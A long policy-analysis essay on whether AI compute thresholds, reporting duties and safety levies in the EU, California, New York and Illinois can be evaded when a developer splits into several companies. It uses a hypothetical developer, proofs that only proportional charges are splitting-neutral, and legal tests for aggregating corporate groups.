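# Should AI compute thresholds and safety levies give the same result when one developer splits into several?

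## What AI thresholds and levies count, and what it means to split a developer

Several governments now place special legal duties on developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The duties apply above a threshold, usually an amount of computing power or yearly revenue. Some governments also charge developers above the threshold for the cost of supervising them. But a company can split its business between two subsidiaries, pass a half-trained model to a sister firm, sell off part of itself, or move its computers into a separate company. The same work may then fall below the threshold or incur a different charge. Whether the law should prevent this depends on what the threshold measures and how the company has split.

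### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, as the model processes data. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations during training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an early defence of compute as a regulatory measure, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish this total from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second (FLOP/s). In their example, one Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion operations per second completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 10,000 such chips would have to run continuously for a year to complete 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of that size would cost about $70 million, on what they call a rather optimistic assumption about rental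 rates.

The case for using compute as a sign of danger starts with scaling laws, the experimental finding that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if misused and have more people relying on them. Compute is also a practical measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Because compute tracks cost, a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms.

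Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to evade because a developer that trains with less compute gets a weaker model. This is persuasive for a developer that actually uses less compute, but it doesn't apply to one that carries out all the same operations and records half of them as a second company's.

Compute is still a crude measure of risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of the three links is tight, and they want compute to serve only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself deciding which precautions a developer must take. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Each year, better algorithms reach a given capability with fewer operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to the growing weight of reinforcement learning, which follows the large initial training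 run (pre-training), and of the compute a model uses while it answers. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold regimes, found none that attaches a duty to the compute used in answering. Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one camp that favours well-designed thresholds, another that rejects them, and a third that would accept them only alongside closer measures of risk. A crude threshold catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, whoever owns them. It is a separate fault that paperwork might move a developer across the threshold, and a more accurate measure of risk would not by itself fix this.

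Lawmakers must also choose which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later adjustments usually took around 1 percent as much compute. But a recital of the EU's AI Act includes later stages in the total, and California's statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, adds "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The argument that later stages are too small to matter has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown. However, if the total covers several stages, several companies can divide those stages between them.

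### The lines in force at the end of 2026

The European Union has the lowest threshold. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose once its training exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and imposes heavier duties on its provider. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, notes that the EU's AI Office can also designate a model below this threshold. A provider that kept its model just under 10^25 FLOP could therefore still face the heavier duties.

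California, New York and Illinois share a two-tier design. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates (companies under the same control), exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's legislature first defined large developers by compute, then amended the definition to use California's revenue test instead, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

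| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy | Since August 2, 2025; older models by August 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same dates; Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
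| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; upper tier also over $500 million revenue with affiliates | Transparency and incident reports; upper tier adds a published safety framework | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As California; upper tier adds disclosure statement and a charge | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As New York; upper tier adds yearly independent audit | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
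| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill only) | 10^26 operations; upper tiers by revenue and AI spending | Reports; upper tiers add audit and independent verification | Not enacted |

CSIS gives January 2027 as the start date for California's law too. This appears to be a mistake, because Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025 and California statutes normally take effect on the following January 1.

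No federal statute sets such a threshold. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the order his administration issued in June 2026 is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, remains a bill. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a new outline on November 19 under which stricter state laws would remain in force. The revised text had not appeared by the end of that month. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), closes a loophole for Chinese developers that rented restricted chips in overseas data centres.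 The rule is an export control and sets no safety duties for domestic developers.

Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number above the threshold will reach about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. As more developers come near the threshold, more of them could change which side of it they fall on by splitting.

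### Thresholds, reporting duties and levies

A threshold only determines which developers have duties. The burden comes from the duties the legislature attaches to it, which may require developers to do work or pay money.

In New York, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large one must also write and follow a safety framework, and every three months send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Much of this work is fixed per company, regardless of size. A company with revenue of $600 million writes one framework, as does a company a hundred times its size, but two separate large companies must write two.

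A levy may fund supervision, or it may put a price on risk so that developers take less of it. The levies in the new state laws fund supervision. New York bars a large frontier developer from operating there unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid what Morrison Foerster describes as a pro rata assessment to fund the program. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to pay "its pro rata share of the cost of administration", along with any deficit from earlier years, but gives no formula for the share. A company that split in two could owe two shares if the agency divided its costs equally among developers, but the combined bill might not change if the agency divided them by revenue.

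### Company, model or hardware

Every threshold and every levy needs a base, the quantity it is measured on, and the base belongs to one of three things.

A rule that counts the company uses figures such as revenue or research spending, and the FRONTIER Act bill uses both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) of the July version defines a large frontier developer as one with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI-related development spending. For the "very large" tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Both measures include affiliates and cover 36 months. The definition of spending in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) applies whether the company expensed or capitalized the money, so a company cannot reduce its counted spending by choosing one accounting treatment over the other.

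A rule that applies to each model measures the compute used to train it, as the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds do. The law must still assign the duties for that model to somebody, and when two firms have worked on it, it is not obvious who that is.

Counting hardware means counting chips or their combined speed, regardless of what they are computing. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of this type for large computing clusters, alongside its threshold for models. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of such clusters to identify their customers. Proposals for international agreements go further and would license or monitor the hardware itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists several, with thresholds ranging from 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about two servers) to 10^18 FLOP/s (on the order of a thousand H100s).

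The American state laws combine two of these bases. Their upper tier requires both a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million, so a developer could leave the tier through a split that brought either figure below its threshold.

### Splitting invariance

A rule has splitting invariance if total duties and charges stay the same when one developer splits into several and the underlying activity does not change. The total is the sum across all the resulting companies, however it is divided among them. If the total can fall when a developer splits, the rule rewards splitting. If it rises, as it would under a flat fee for each company, the rule rewards merging instead. A rule is splitting-proof when no developer can lower its total burden by splitting, and merging-proof when no group of developers can lower their total burden by merging.

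The intuition behind invariance is that the same activity should carry the same burden whatever its legal form. Supervision exists because of what a model can do, and a model can do the same things whether one company or three developed it. If the burden depended on the number of companies, two developers doing identical work would owe different amounts, and the one with better legal advice would owe less. Developers would also have a reason to restructure to reduce their obligations, possibly in ways that make it harder to see who is responsible for safety.

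This intuition assumes that the activity stays the same after the split, and much of the disagreement starts with that assumption. New owners may train different models, spend less, compete with each other or refuse to share what they know. In that case, the split has probably changed the activity as well as its legal form.

### Alder and its four splits

To make the cases comparable, this section uses an invented developer, Alder, which has revenue of $800 million a year and one model, trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The computing cost about $112 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Before any split, Alder is above every enacted threshold in the table and is a large frontier developer in all three states. It could split in four ways.

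- **Split (a), two subsidiaries.** Alder places its business in two subsidiaries with revenue of $400 million each. The model is untouched, whichever subsidiary holds it. Neither subsidiary reaches $500 million on its own, though together they still take in $800 million.
- **Split (b), a chain.** One sister company trains the model with 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and hands it to another, which continues training the same model with a further 0.8 × 10^26. The finished model embodies 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as before, but neither company has itself performed 10^26 operations.
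- **Split (c), a sale.** Alder sells its halves to unrelated owners, and each new firm trains its own model with 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The sum of all computing is the same as before, but no model of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP comes out of it.
- **Split (d), the data centre.** Alder moves its data centre into a separate company and rents the computing back. It keeps its model and its customers, while the chips now belong to somebody else in law.

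The sizes in these cases are close to the American thresholds but far from the European one. Half of Alder's training run is still eight times the European threshold of 10^25, and Alder would have to split the run into sixteen equal parts for none of them to exceed it.

Splits (a) and (b) are formal splits, which create new legal entities but leave control and activity unchanged. The same managers decide what to train and when to release it, and the same shareholders take the profit. Split (d) is also formal for as long as Alder's owners control the data-centre company. Split (c) is a real separation, because the parts have different owners and managers and act independently. The intuition for invariance is strongest for formal splits, because they change only the legal structure. In split (c), two weaker models replace one stronger one. If the scaling laws hold, that is a difference in capability,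 which the compute threshold is used as a proxy for.

Ownership alone does not always determine which kind of split has occurred. Suppose Alder sold 60 percent of the second company in split (b) to outside investors but kept a contract under which that company may train only Alder's models, on Alder's schedule. The company would have new majority owners but still could not act independently.

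## Which thresholds and charges splitting can change

Alder earns $800 million a year whether one company collects the money or two subsidiaries collect $400 million each. Its total charges and duties stay the same only if the rule has a particular mathematical form, which can be derived with a little algebra. That form excludes most features that legislatures put into levies and thresholds.

### Two inequalities

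Let t(x) be the burden on a single company with base x, whether a payment or the cost of carrying out a duty. For now, suppose that the regulator assesses each company separately and ignores who owns it.

A company with base x + y now divides into one company with base x and another with base y. A rule is splitting-proof if, for every x and y,

t(x + y) ≤ t(x) + t(y),

so the undivided company never bears more than its parts would. A rule is merging-proof if the inequality always runs the other way:

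t(x + y) ≥ t(x) + t(y).

Applying either inequality repeatedly extends it to any number of parts. *Progressive and Merging-proof Taxation* (Ju and Moreno-Ternero, 2009) defines the same two properties for income tax. Economists also use them for awards, such as the payments to a bankrupt firm's creditors. For awards the inequalities are reversed, because a creditor wants a larger total and a taxpayer wants a smaller one. According to *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026), the literature on awards usually calls the properties "no advantageous splitting" and "no advantageous merging".

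Both definitions assume that the bases of the parts add up to the base of the whole. This holds for training compute, since two runs of 0.8 × 10^26 operations total 1.6 × 10^26, but it can fail for revenue. If Alder moved its data centre into a separate company and paid that company $200 million a year in rent, the two companies' gross revenues would add up to $1 billion, although outside customers still paid only $800 million. A charge on gross revenue would rise even if its rate were the same for everyone. To avoid this, a rule has to exclude sales between affiliates, as consolidated accounts do.

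### Why a charge that passes both tests is proportional

Suppose that a charge is never negative and satisfies both inequalities. Five steps show that it must be a fixed percentage of the base.

1. The two inequalities can both hold only if t(x + y) = t(x) + t(y) for every x and y. Mathematicians call this Cauchy's functional equation.
2. Setting x and y to zero gives t(0) = 2t(0), so t(0) = 0. A company with no base pays nothing.
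3. Adding a base to itself n times gives t(nx) = n·t(x), so a company ten times as large pays ten times as much. Dividing a base into n equal parts gives t(x/n) = t(x)/n. If c stands for t(1), the charge on one unit, then t(q) = cq for every whole number or fraction q.
4. A larger base never pays less. If y is larger than x, then t(y) = t(x) + t(y − x), and the last term cannot be negative.
5. Any remaining number, such as the square root of 2, lies between two fractions that can be as close together as one likes. By step 4, its charge lies between theirs. As the fractions close in, the only value left is t(x) = cx.

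Step 3 is nearly enough for an actual levy, because companies count revenue in whole cents and compute in whole operations. The last two steps close a gap that matters only for the mathematical proof.

A charge that the regulator assesses company by company is therefore neutral between one company and several only if it has no exemption, cap, flat fee or rising rate. A levy of 0.375 percent on all revenue is neutral because Alder would pay $3 million as a single company, or $1.5 million through each of two subsidiaries with $400 million in revenue.

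The result first appeared in the study of a related problem, how to divide a fixed sum among people with claims on it. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, trace it to O'Neill's work on bankruptcy. O'Neill needed several further assumptions, among them that claimants' names don't matter and that small changes in claims cause only small changes in awards. Later authors removed these, and Ju and colleagues showed that ruling out gains by pairs of claimants is enough to leave only the proportional rule, as long as awards have some upper or lower bound. The result doesn't depend on a particular model of how companies behave, and lawmakers are unlikely to find a formula that avoids it.

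Proportionality has to hold for the amount a company actually pays, not just on average. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) studied Bitcoin, where miners use computing power to compete for a prize that goes to one of them at a time. Each miner's chance of winning is proportional to the power it contributes. Miners who care only about their average reward gain nothing by splitting into several accounts or by pooling. Miners who dislike risk gain from pooling because it smooths their income. Chen and colleagues proved that, with such miners, no non-zero rule that treats miners alike and stays within its budget can prevent both splitting and pooling. Paying every miner a fixed share removes the problem.

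A regulator might choose one developer a year by lottery, with odds proportional to revenue, and make it pay for a full safety audit. Each developer's expected cost would be proportional to its revenue, but two cautious developers could still gain by merging and sharing the risk.

### Exemptions, rising rates, caps and flat fees

The table compares six schedules, each set so that Alder pays $3 million if it does not split. It also applies them to a developer ten times as large. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

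| Schedule, for each company | One with 800 | Two with 400 each | One with 8,000 | Two with 4,000 each | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375% of all revenue | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | Both |
| 1% of revenue above 500 | 3 | 0 | 75 | 70 | Merging-proof only |
| 0.25% up to 400, 0.5% above | 3 | 2 | 39 | 38 | Merging-proof only |
| 0.5% of revenue, capped at 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | Splitting-proof only |
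| Flat fee of 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | Splitting-proof only |
| 3 if revenue exceeds 500, otherwise nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Neither |

An exemption rewards splitting because each new company gets its own exemption. At a rate of 1 percent, a $500 million exemption saves a company at most $5 million a year. Alder's bill is less than that, so adding one company would eliminate it. The developer with $8 billion would save $5 million of its $75 million bill by adding one company, and would need sixteen companies in total to pay nothing. Splitting therefore saves the largest share of the bill for developers not far above the exemption. A rising rate also rewards splitting, because each new company starts at the lowest rate.

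Neither of these schedules rewards merging, however. Ju and Moreno-Ternero explain why for progressive taxes, under which the average rate never falls as income rises. After a merger, the combined income faces an average rate no lower than either taxpayer faced before, so the total tax can't fall. They prove that progressive rules are merging-proof, meaning that merging never lowers the total tax, under two technical conditions, one of which, continuity, excludes sudden jumps in the tax. But a merging-proof charge need not be progressive. A charge of $1 million for every complete $100 million of revenue is merging-proof, because a merger preserves every complete $100 million and may combine leftover amounts into another. It isn't progressive, because a company with $150 million pays a lower average rate than one with $100 million.

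If the average rate falls as companies grow, splitting raises the bill. With a flat fee, for example, Alder would pay twice after dividing, while two unrelated developers could save a fee by merging. Ju and Moreno-Ternero's counterpart is a head tax, which takes the same amount from everyone who can afford it. A cap on the charge has the same effect on companies large enough to reach it. A charge that grows with the square root of compute is splitting-proof, since dividing a developer in half would raise the total by about 41 percent. One that grows with the square of compute is merging-proof, but dividing in half would halve the total. Chen and colleagues apply squares and square roots to mining rewards, where the square is splitting-proof and the square root is merging-proof because miners want a larger total.

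A developer may be able to lower its levy without creating a new company. Suppose Alder already has two subsidiaries, with revenues of $700 million and $100 million. Under the levy with the exemption, the larger one pays $2 million. If Alder moves $200 million of contracts to the smaller one, their revenues become $500 million and $300 million, and neither pays anything. Ju and colleagues call a rule reallocation-proof if such transfers can't change the total charge. For a charge on each company, the only reallocation-proof rule is a fixed fee plus a fixed percentage of revenue, t(x) = a + cx, where x is the company's revenue. The total still depends on the number of companies, because each one pays the fee a.

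The purely proportional charge avoids all these effects, but it applies to every developer. At 0.375 percent, a start-up with revenue of $1 million would owe $3,750 and have to file a return, and the regulator might spend more collecting small payments than it received. If a legislature exempts small firms and assesses each company separately, some larger developers can gain by splitting.

### All-or-nothing thresholds

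Most duties in the new state laws don't grow with a company's size. California's upper tier is close to all-or-nothing because, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's obligations fall only on large frontier developers. Compliance is also a recurring expense, since a developer must update its safety framework every year (ZwillGen, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before the statute, acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp boundaries between developers. A developer just above a threshold would therefore benefit from falling below it.

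Let T be the threshold and F the fixed cost of the duties that apply above it. Each company is again assessed separately. A developer with a base between T and 2T can split into two companies at or below T, which reduces its cost from F to zero. If the base is above 2T, at least one of the two companies must remain above the threshold, so splitting in two saves nothing. If both remain above it, they pay the fixed cost twice, for a total of 2F. This is probably an upper estimate, because the second set of documents may cost less than the first when sister companies can reuse much of the text.

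A very large developer could still avoid the duties by splitting into enough companies, but the number needed rises quickly with revenue. With a threshold of $500 million, Alder needs two companies and a developer with revenue of $50 billion needs a hundred. Suppose that each extra company costs $500,000 a year to run and the duties cost $3 million. Splitting then saves money only for a developer that needs six companies or fewer, which means revenue of up to $3 billion. The cost of splitting is therefore a fairly good deterrent for the largest developers but a poor one for those just above the threshold.

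The incentives to merge also depend on size. Two independent developers with $300 million each would take on the duties if they merged, whereas two with $600 million each already have the duties and would only have to carry them out once after merging. An all-or-nothing threshold is thus neither splitting-proof nor merging-proof, and whether it encourages developers to split or merge depends on how large they are.

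The American upper tier requires both compute and revenue. If each company were assessed separately, Alder could also avoid the tier by putting its model in one subsidiary and its customers in another, however large each was. Extending the proof to two bases shows that a neutral charge on revenue x and compute z must equal t(x, 0) + t(0, z), which makes it one percentage of revenue plus one rate per unit of compute. A charge that applies only when both bases are large can't take this form.

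The enacted laws count affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot leave the revenue-based tier by moving its model into a subsidiary with no customers.

### Reporting duties

t(x) can include the cost of writing reports but not their value to a regulator. Two companies may write twice as many pages as one and still tell the regulator less. A reporting duty passes the corresponding test if the separate reports, read together, contain everything the single report would have contained.

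Lists pass this test easily. If Alder would have reported six safety incidents as a single company and its two subsidiaries report four and two, the regulator has the same information. It only has to avoid counting an incident twice when both subsidiaries report it.

Risk assessments are harder to divide because they combine facts that different parts of a business hold. Morrison Foerster says that under both the New York and California laws, a large developer's transparency report includes the results of the assessments made under its framework. Suppose that Alder's training subsidiary finds that its model can write working attack software, but judges the risk acceptable because Alder's sales subsidiary checks customers' identities. The sales subsidiary knows that these checks often fail. An undivided Alder would have had to weigh the two findings against each other, but after the split,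 the training subsidiary can publish an honest assessment that relies on checks it has never examined.

Counting affiliates' revenue doesn't fix this, because the sales subsidiary has trained no model. It therefore isn't a frontier developer in either state and doesn't have to file its own report. Similarly, if one subsidiary lends the model to another, the lender's managers might argue that this is use by a customer and leave it out of the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A rule requiring the reporting company to include what its affiliates know and do could close both gaps.

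Regulators can also combine separate reports themselves if they know which companies are affiliated. New York's disclosure statement includes ownership information for privately or closely held companies, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. That would help the state match sister companies that both file, but a company that has fallen below the threshold files no statement. The law also gives rule-making authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. The office might use it to ask affiliates for a joint report, if its authority extends that far.

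### Adding up the group

Group aggregation prevents formal splits from changing the burden, without any change to the schedule. The regulator adds the bases of all affiliates, G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, leaving out sales between them, and calculates one burden t(G) for the group. A formal split rearranges the individual bases but doesn't change G, so it can't change t(G). This holds for any schedule t, including those with exemptions, caps, rising rates or all-or-nothing thresholds. In the table, Alder would pay $3 million under every schedule, before and after dividing.

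However, the group must bear t(G) only once. If the regulator used the group's revenue to decide whether a duty applied and then imposed the whole duty on every affiliate, a group with two subsidiaries would do the work twice. This could happen under California's definition of a large frontier developer, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. Two sister companies that had each trained a model above 10^26 operations would each be a large frontier developer because of their combined revenue, and on a literal reading each would owe a framework. Counting their revenue together would stop them from avoiding the tier, but the duplicated duty would give them a reason to merge. To prevent this, the regulator can charge each affiliate in proportion to its share of the group's base, so that Alder's two equal subsidiaries pay $1.5 million each. It can also accept one framework or report covering all the affiliates.

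What a developer can no longer change by splitting, it may still change by moving a company out of the group. Bringing a company with base x into a group with base G changes the total burden by

t(G + x) − t(G) − t(x).

Under the 1 percent levy above $500 million, Alder's two halves owe $3 million more as one group than as two, so Alder would like the regulator to treat them as unrelated. Under a flat fee of $3 million per group, two developers owe $3 million less as one group, so unrelated developers would want to count as one. Under a proportional charge, the total is the same either way, as long as the group's base is the sum of its members' bases. A proportional charge on training compute therefore needs no definition of a group, but one on revenue still needs a definition to identify the sales between affiliates that it should leave out. Under every other schedule, the total bill depends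 on which companies count as one group.

Alder could sell 60 percent of one half and still direct its work by contract. If control under the 1 percent levy meant only majority ownership, the two halves would then count as separate and owe nothing. If it also included decision-making power, they would still count as one group and owe $3 million.

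## The case for counting the whole corporate group

Counting affiliates together stops a formal split from changing a developer's burden. It also makes sense because some dangers of advanced AI come from how a business guards its secrets and uses its own models, and dividing the business into two companies on paper doesn't change those practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, therefore want the law to focus more on large AI developers as businesses than on particular models or uses. They leave open whether "the developer" means one company or everything under the same control, although their argument mostly favours the second.

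### Risks that testing one model would miss

Some safety failures don't involve a developer's own models. If a developer guards a powerful algorithm badly, a foreign government could steal it and use it to build dangerous models. A developer that vets new employees carelessly may hire someone who sabotages its security systems. A law that only required developers to test their models would address neither problem.

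Other risks arise when a developer combines its models. In one example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a developer has a highly capable AI agent, which can carry out tasks on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has this knowledge. Each might pass a separate test, yet together they could pose a serious risk. A developer might also use a model with undetected faults to build later models or monitor its own cybersecurity, and those faults could then spread through much of its work. If it used a model to trade on financial markets, the danger would depend partly on the staff and other software involved.

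The paper compares AI developers with banks. A bank's products change quickly, and a safe one can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so American law regulates many financial firms as whole firms. It regulates medicines product by product. Once a medicine has left the factory, the manufacturer's actions don't usually make it more dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan write mostly about single companies, but they also mention "closely related groups of entities", and their reasoning extends to such groups. If one Alder subsidiary owns the capable agent and the other owns the weaker model, the same managers can still combine them. If both subsidiaries use one network, an intruder who breaks into either may reach the secrets of both. These risks depend on who can give orders and who has access, and common control usually determines both.

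The argument is weaker for a conglomerate whose parts have little to do with each other. An AI laboratory and an insurance company may have the same owner but separate staff, computers and managers. Poor security at the insurer is then little evidence of poor security at the laboratory. Because the owner controls both businesses, it could combine them, and a legislature has to decide whether that possibility is enough reason to count them together.

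### A threshold on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a law of this kind covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development for broadly capable models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and would also consider a threshold based only on computing spending, or one that combines spending with training compute.

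Their main practical claim is that a threshold based on company spending is easier to keep current than one based on models, which they think will become a worse guide to danger as training methods change. The leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and legislators without technical training can follow them. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the five to ten American firms that the paper places at the frontier.

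Dividing work among several models also doesn't help a developer avoid a spending threshold. Alder could train ten small models instead of one large one without changing its research budget. The duties needn't depend on the boundaries between models either. The paper suggests that a developer might report regularly on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using, so that nobody has to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. Under such a rule, a developer would gain nothing by dividing its models, though it might still gain by dividing the company.

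The claim about keeping the threshold current is plausible, but the paper supports it with reasoning, not data. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act bill also chose research spending, a year later, but set very different amounts. Averaged over the bill's 36-month period, the lower is about $333 million a year and the higher about $3.3 billion. A threshold that is easy to understand can also be slow to change. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments to California's bill removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers it covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes every year from 2027.

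The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which made the treatment of affiliates more important. Alder's two subsidiaries each have revenue of $400 million, so each would have exceeded the old threshold on its own, but they exceed the new one only if the law combines their revenue.

### Four ways to join separate companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a developer could create several companies and divide its research spending so that none exceeds the threshold. Suppose that Alder spends $1.4 billion a year on research, then splits the work between two subsidiaries that spend $700 million each. The sample wording applies to "an individual or entity" that has spent more than $1 billion, so read literally it covers neither subsidiary. The parent company might still be covered if it had bought the research from its subsidiaries, but it would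 have a better argument that it was not if it had only invested in their shares.

In reply, the paper names four techniques that other areas of law already use against such manoeuvres. It adds that evasion would be particularly obvious among so few firms.

**Veil piercing** lets a court disregard the separation between a company and its owners and make the owners pay its debts. Courts generally want evidence that the owners abused the company's separate status, and common ownership alone is not enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which the paper cites, a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten companies. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on the facts alleged, but it accepted that a larger corporate business could be responsible for a company that was merely a fragment of it.

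Under **substantive consolidation**, a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies, and their creditors claim against the combined fund. In *In re Owens Corning* (2005), another case the paper cites, a federal appeals court refused to consolidate. It limited consolidation to companies that had behaved so much like one business that creditors relied on it, or whose affairs had become too entangled to separate without harming every creditor.

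Labour law uses **the integrated enterprise test** to decide whether several companies count as a single employer. Agencies and courts consider how far the companies share operations, management, control of labour relations and ownership. In the 1965 case that the paper cites, the Supreme Court applied the test to a radio station and related companies, whose combined receipts were above the minimum for the National Labor Relations Board to take a case.

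Banking law uses common control tests to decide which companies belong to a bank's group. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, one company controls another if it has at least 25 percent of any class of the other's voting shares or can choose most of the other's directors. Even if neither is true, the Federal Reserve can find, after offering a hearing, that one company has a controlling influence over the other.

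The first two are poor tools for a safety threshold. They mostly determine who pays after a company has caused harm or run out of money, but a developer must know whether it needs a safety framework before anything goes wrong. In both cited cases the court refused, which suggests that courts are cautious about using these powers. Veil piercing could still help later. If Alder put its model in a subsidiary with no assets and the subsidiary couldn't pay a fine, the state might ask a court to make the parent pay.

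The integrated enterprise test is much closer to the paper's purpose, because the 1965 case concerned a threshold measured in receipts. But the test depends on several facts with no fixed weights. Two Alder subsidiaries with the same owner but different managers might not learn whether they were one enterprise until after a long dispute, and by then they could have trained and released a model without a framework.

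Common control tests come closest to giving an answer beforehand, because Alder can look up who owns its shares and who appoints its directors before it spends the money. The third part of the banking test still requires a judgment about influence, but the first two settle the question for ordinary parent companies and subsidiaries. The regulator also doesn't have to prove a motive, which matters because the paper's reply is about bad-faith evasion, while many groups divided their research for tax or other reasons long before anyone proposed these laws.

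The point about obviousness holds for detection, since a regulator watching ten developers would notice if one of them suddenly placed half its researchers in a new company. But the regulator would also need a legal basis for counting the two companies together, and a court might hesitate to penalize a company under a definition that names one entity. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the sample wording would fix this, and the FRONTIER Act bill in effect does the same. The change would also fit the paper's conclusion, which refers to "related entities acting in concert".

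### The wording in California, New York and Illinois

All three states use a common control test, defining an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. A parent, its subsidiary and the subsidiary's own subsidiary are therefore all affiliates of one another. None of the laws defines control, so they lack the numerical part of the banking test.

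| Definition | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | Common control, direct or indirect | Same | Same |
| Revenue for the upper tier | Over $500 million with affiliates, preceding calendar year | Same | Same |
| "Person" | Not defined in the chapter's list | Includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert | Nearly the same as New York |
| Computing that makes a frontier developer | What the person "has used, or intends to use" | Same as California | What went into training the model, with no separate phrase about the person's use |

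The upper tier of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million. The revenue can come from any business in the group, including those unrelated to AI. The definition doesn't say whether to exclude sales between affiliates. The word "collectively" perhaps favours the consolidated figure, which excludes them, but a developer near the threshold could not be sure.

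Affiliates count only towards revenue. To enter either tier, a developer must first be a "person" that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. In California and New York, the definition also refers to the computing that this person has used or intends to use. If two sister companies each carry out half of a training run, combining their revenue does not combine their computing operations.

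The definition of "person" in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could close this gap, because it includes joint ventures, syndicates and any "group of persons acting in concert". Two sister companies that followed one training plan could be such a group. If so, the group would be the frontier developer, and it would have used all the computing in the run. The Illinois General Assembly adopted almost the same definition and also left out the phrase about computing that the person has used, so there are two arguments in Illinois for covering a divided training run.

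California's list of definitions omits "person", so its courts would rely on definitions elsewhere in state law or on the word's ordinary meaning. A company is clearly a legal person, but it is less clear that two cooperating companies are one person. A developer that divided its training between sister companies would therefore have a stronger defence in California than in the other two states.

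Neither New York nor Illinois defines "acting in concert", and a broad reading might group together two laboratories that collaborate on one model but share no owner or management. That could suit a regulator concerned with the finished model, but it goes beyond disregarding the legal divisions within a single business. A narrower reading would require a common plan for the training run itself.

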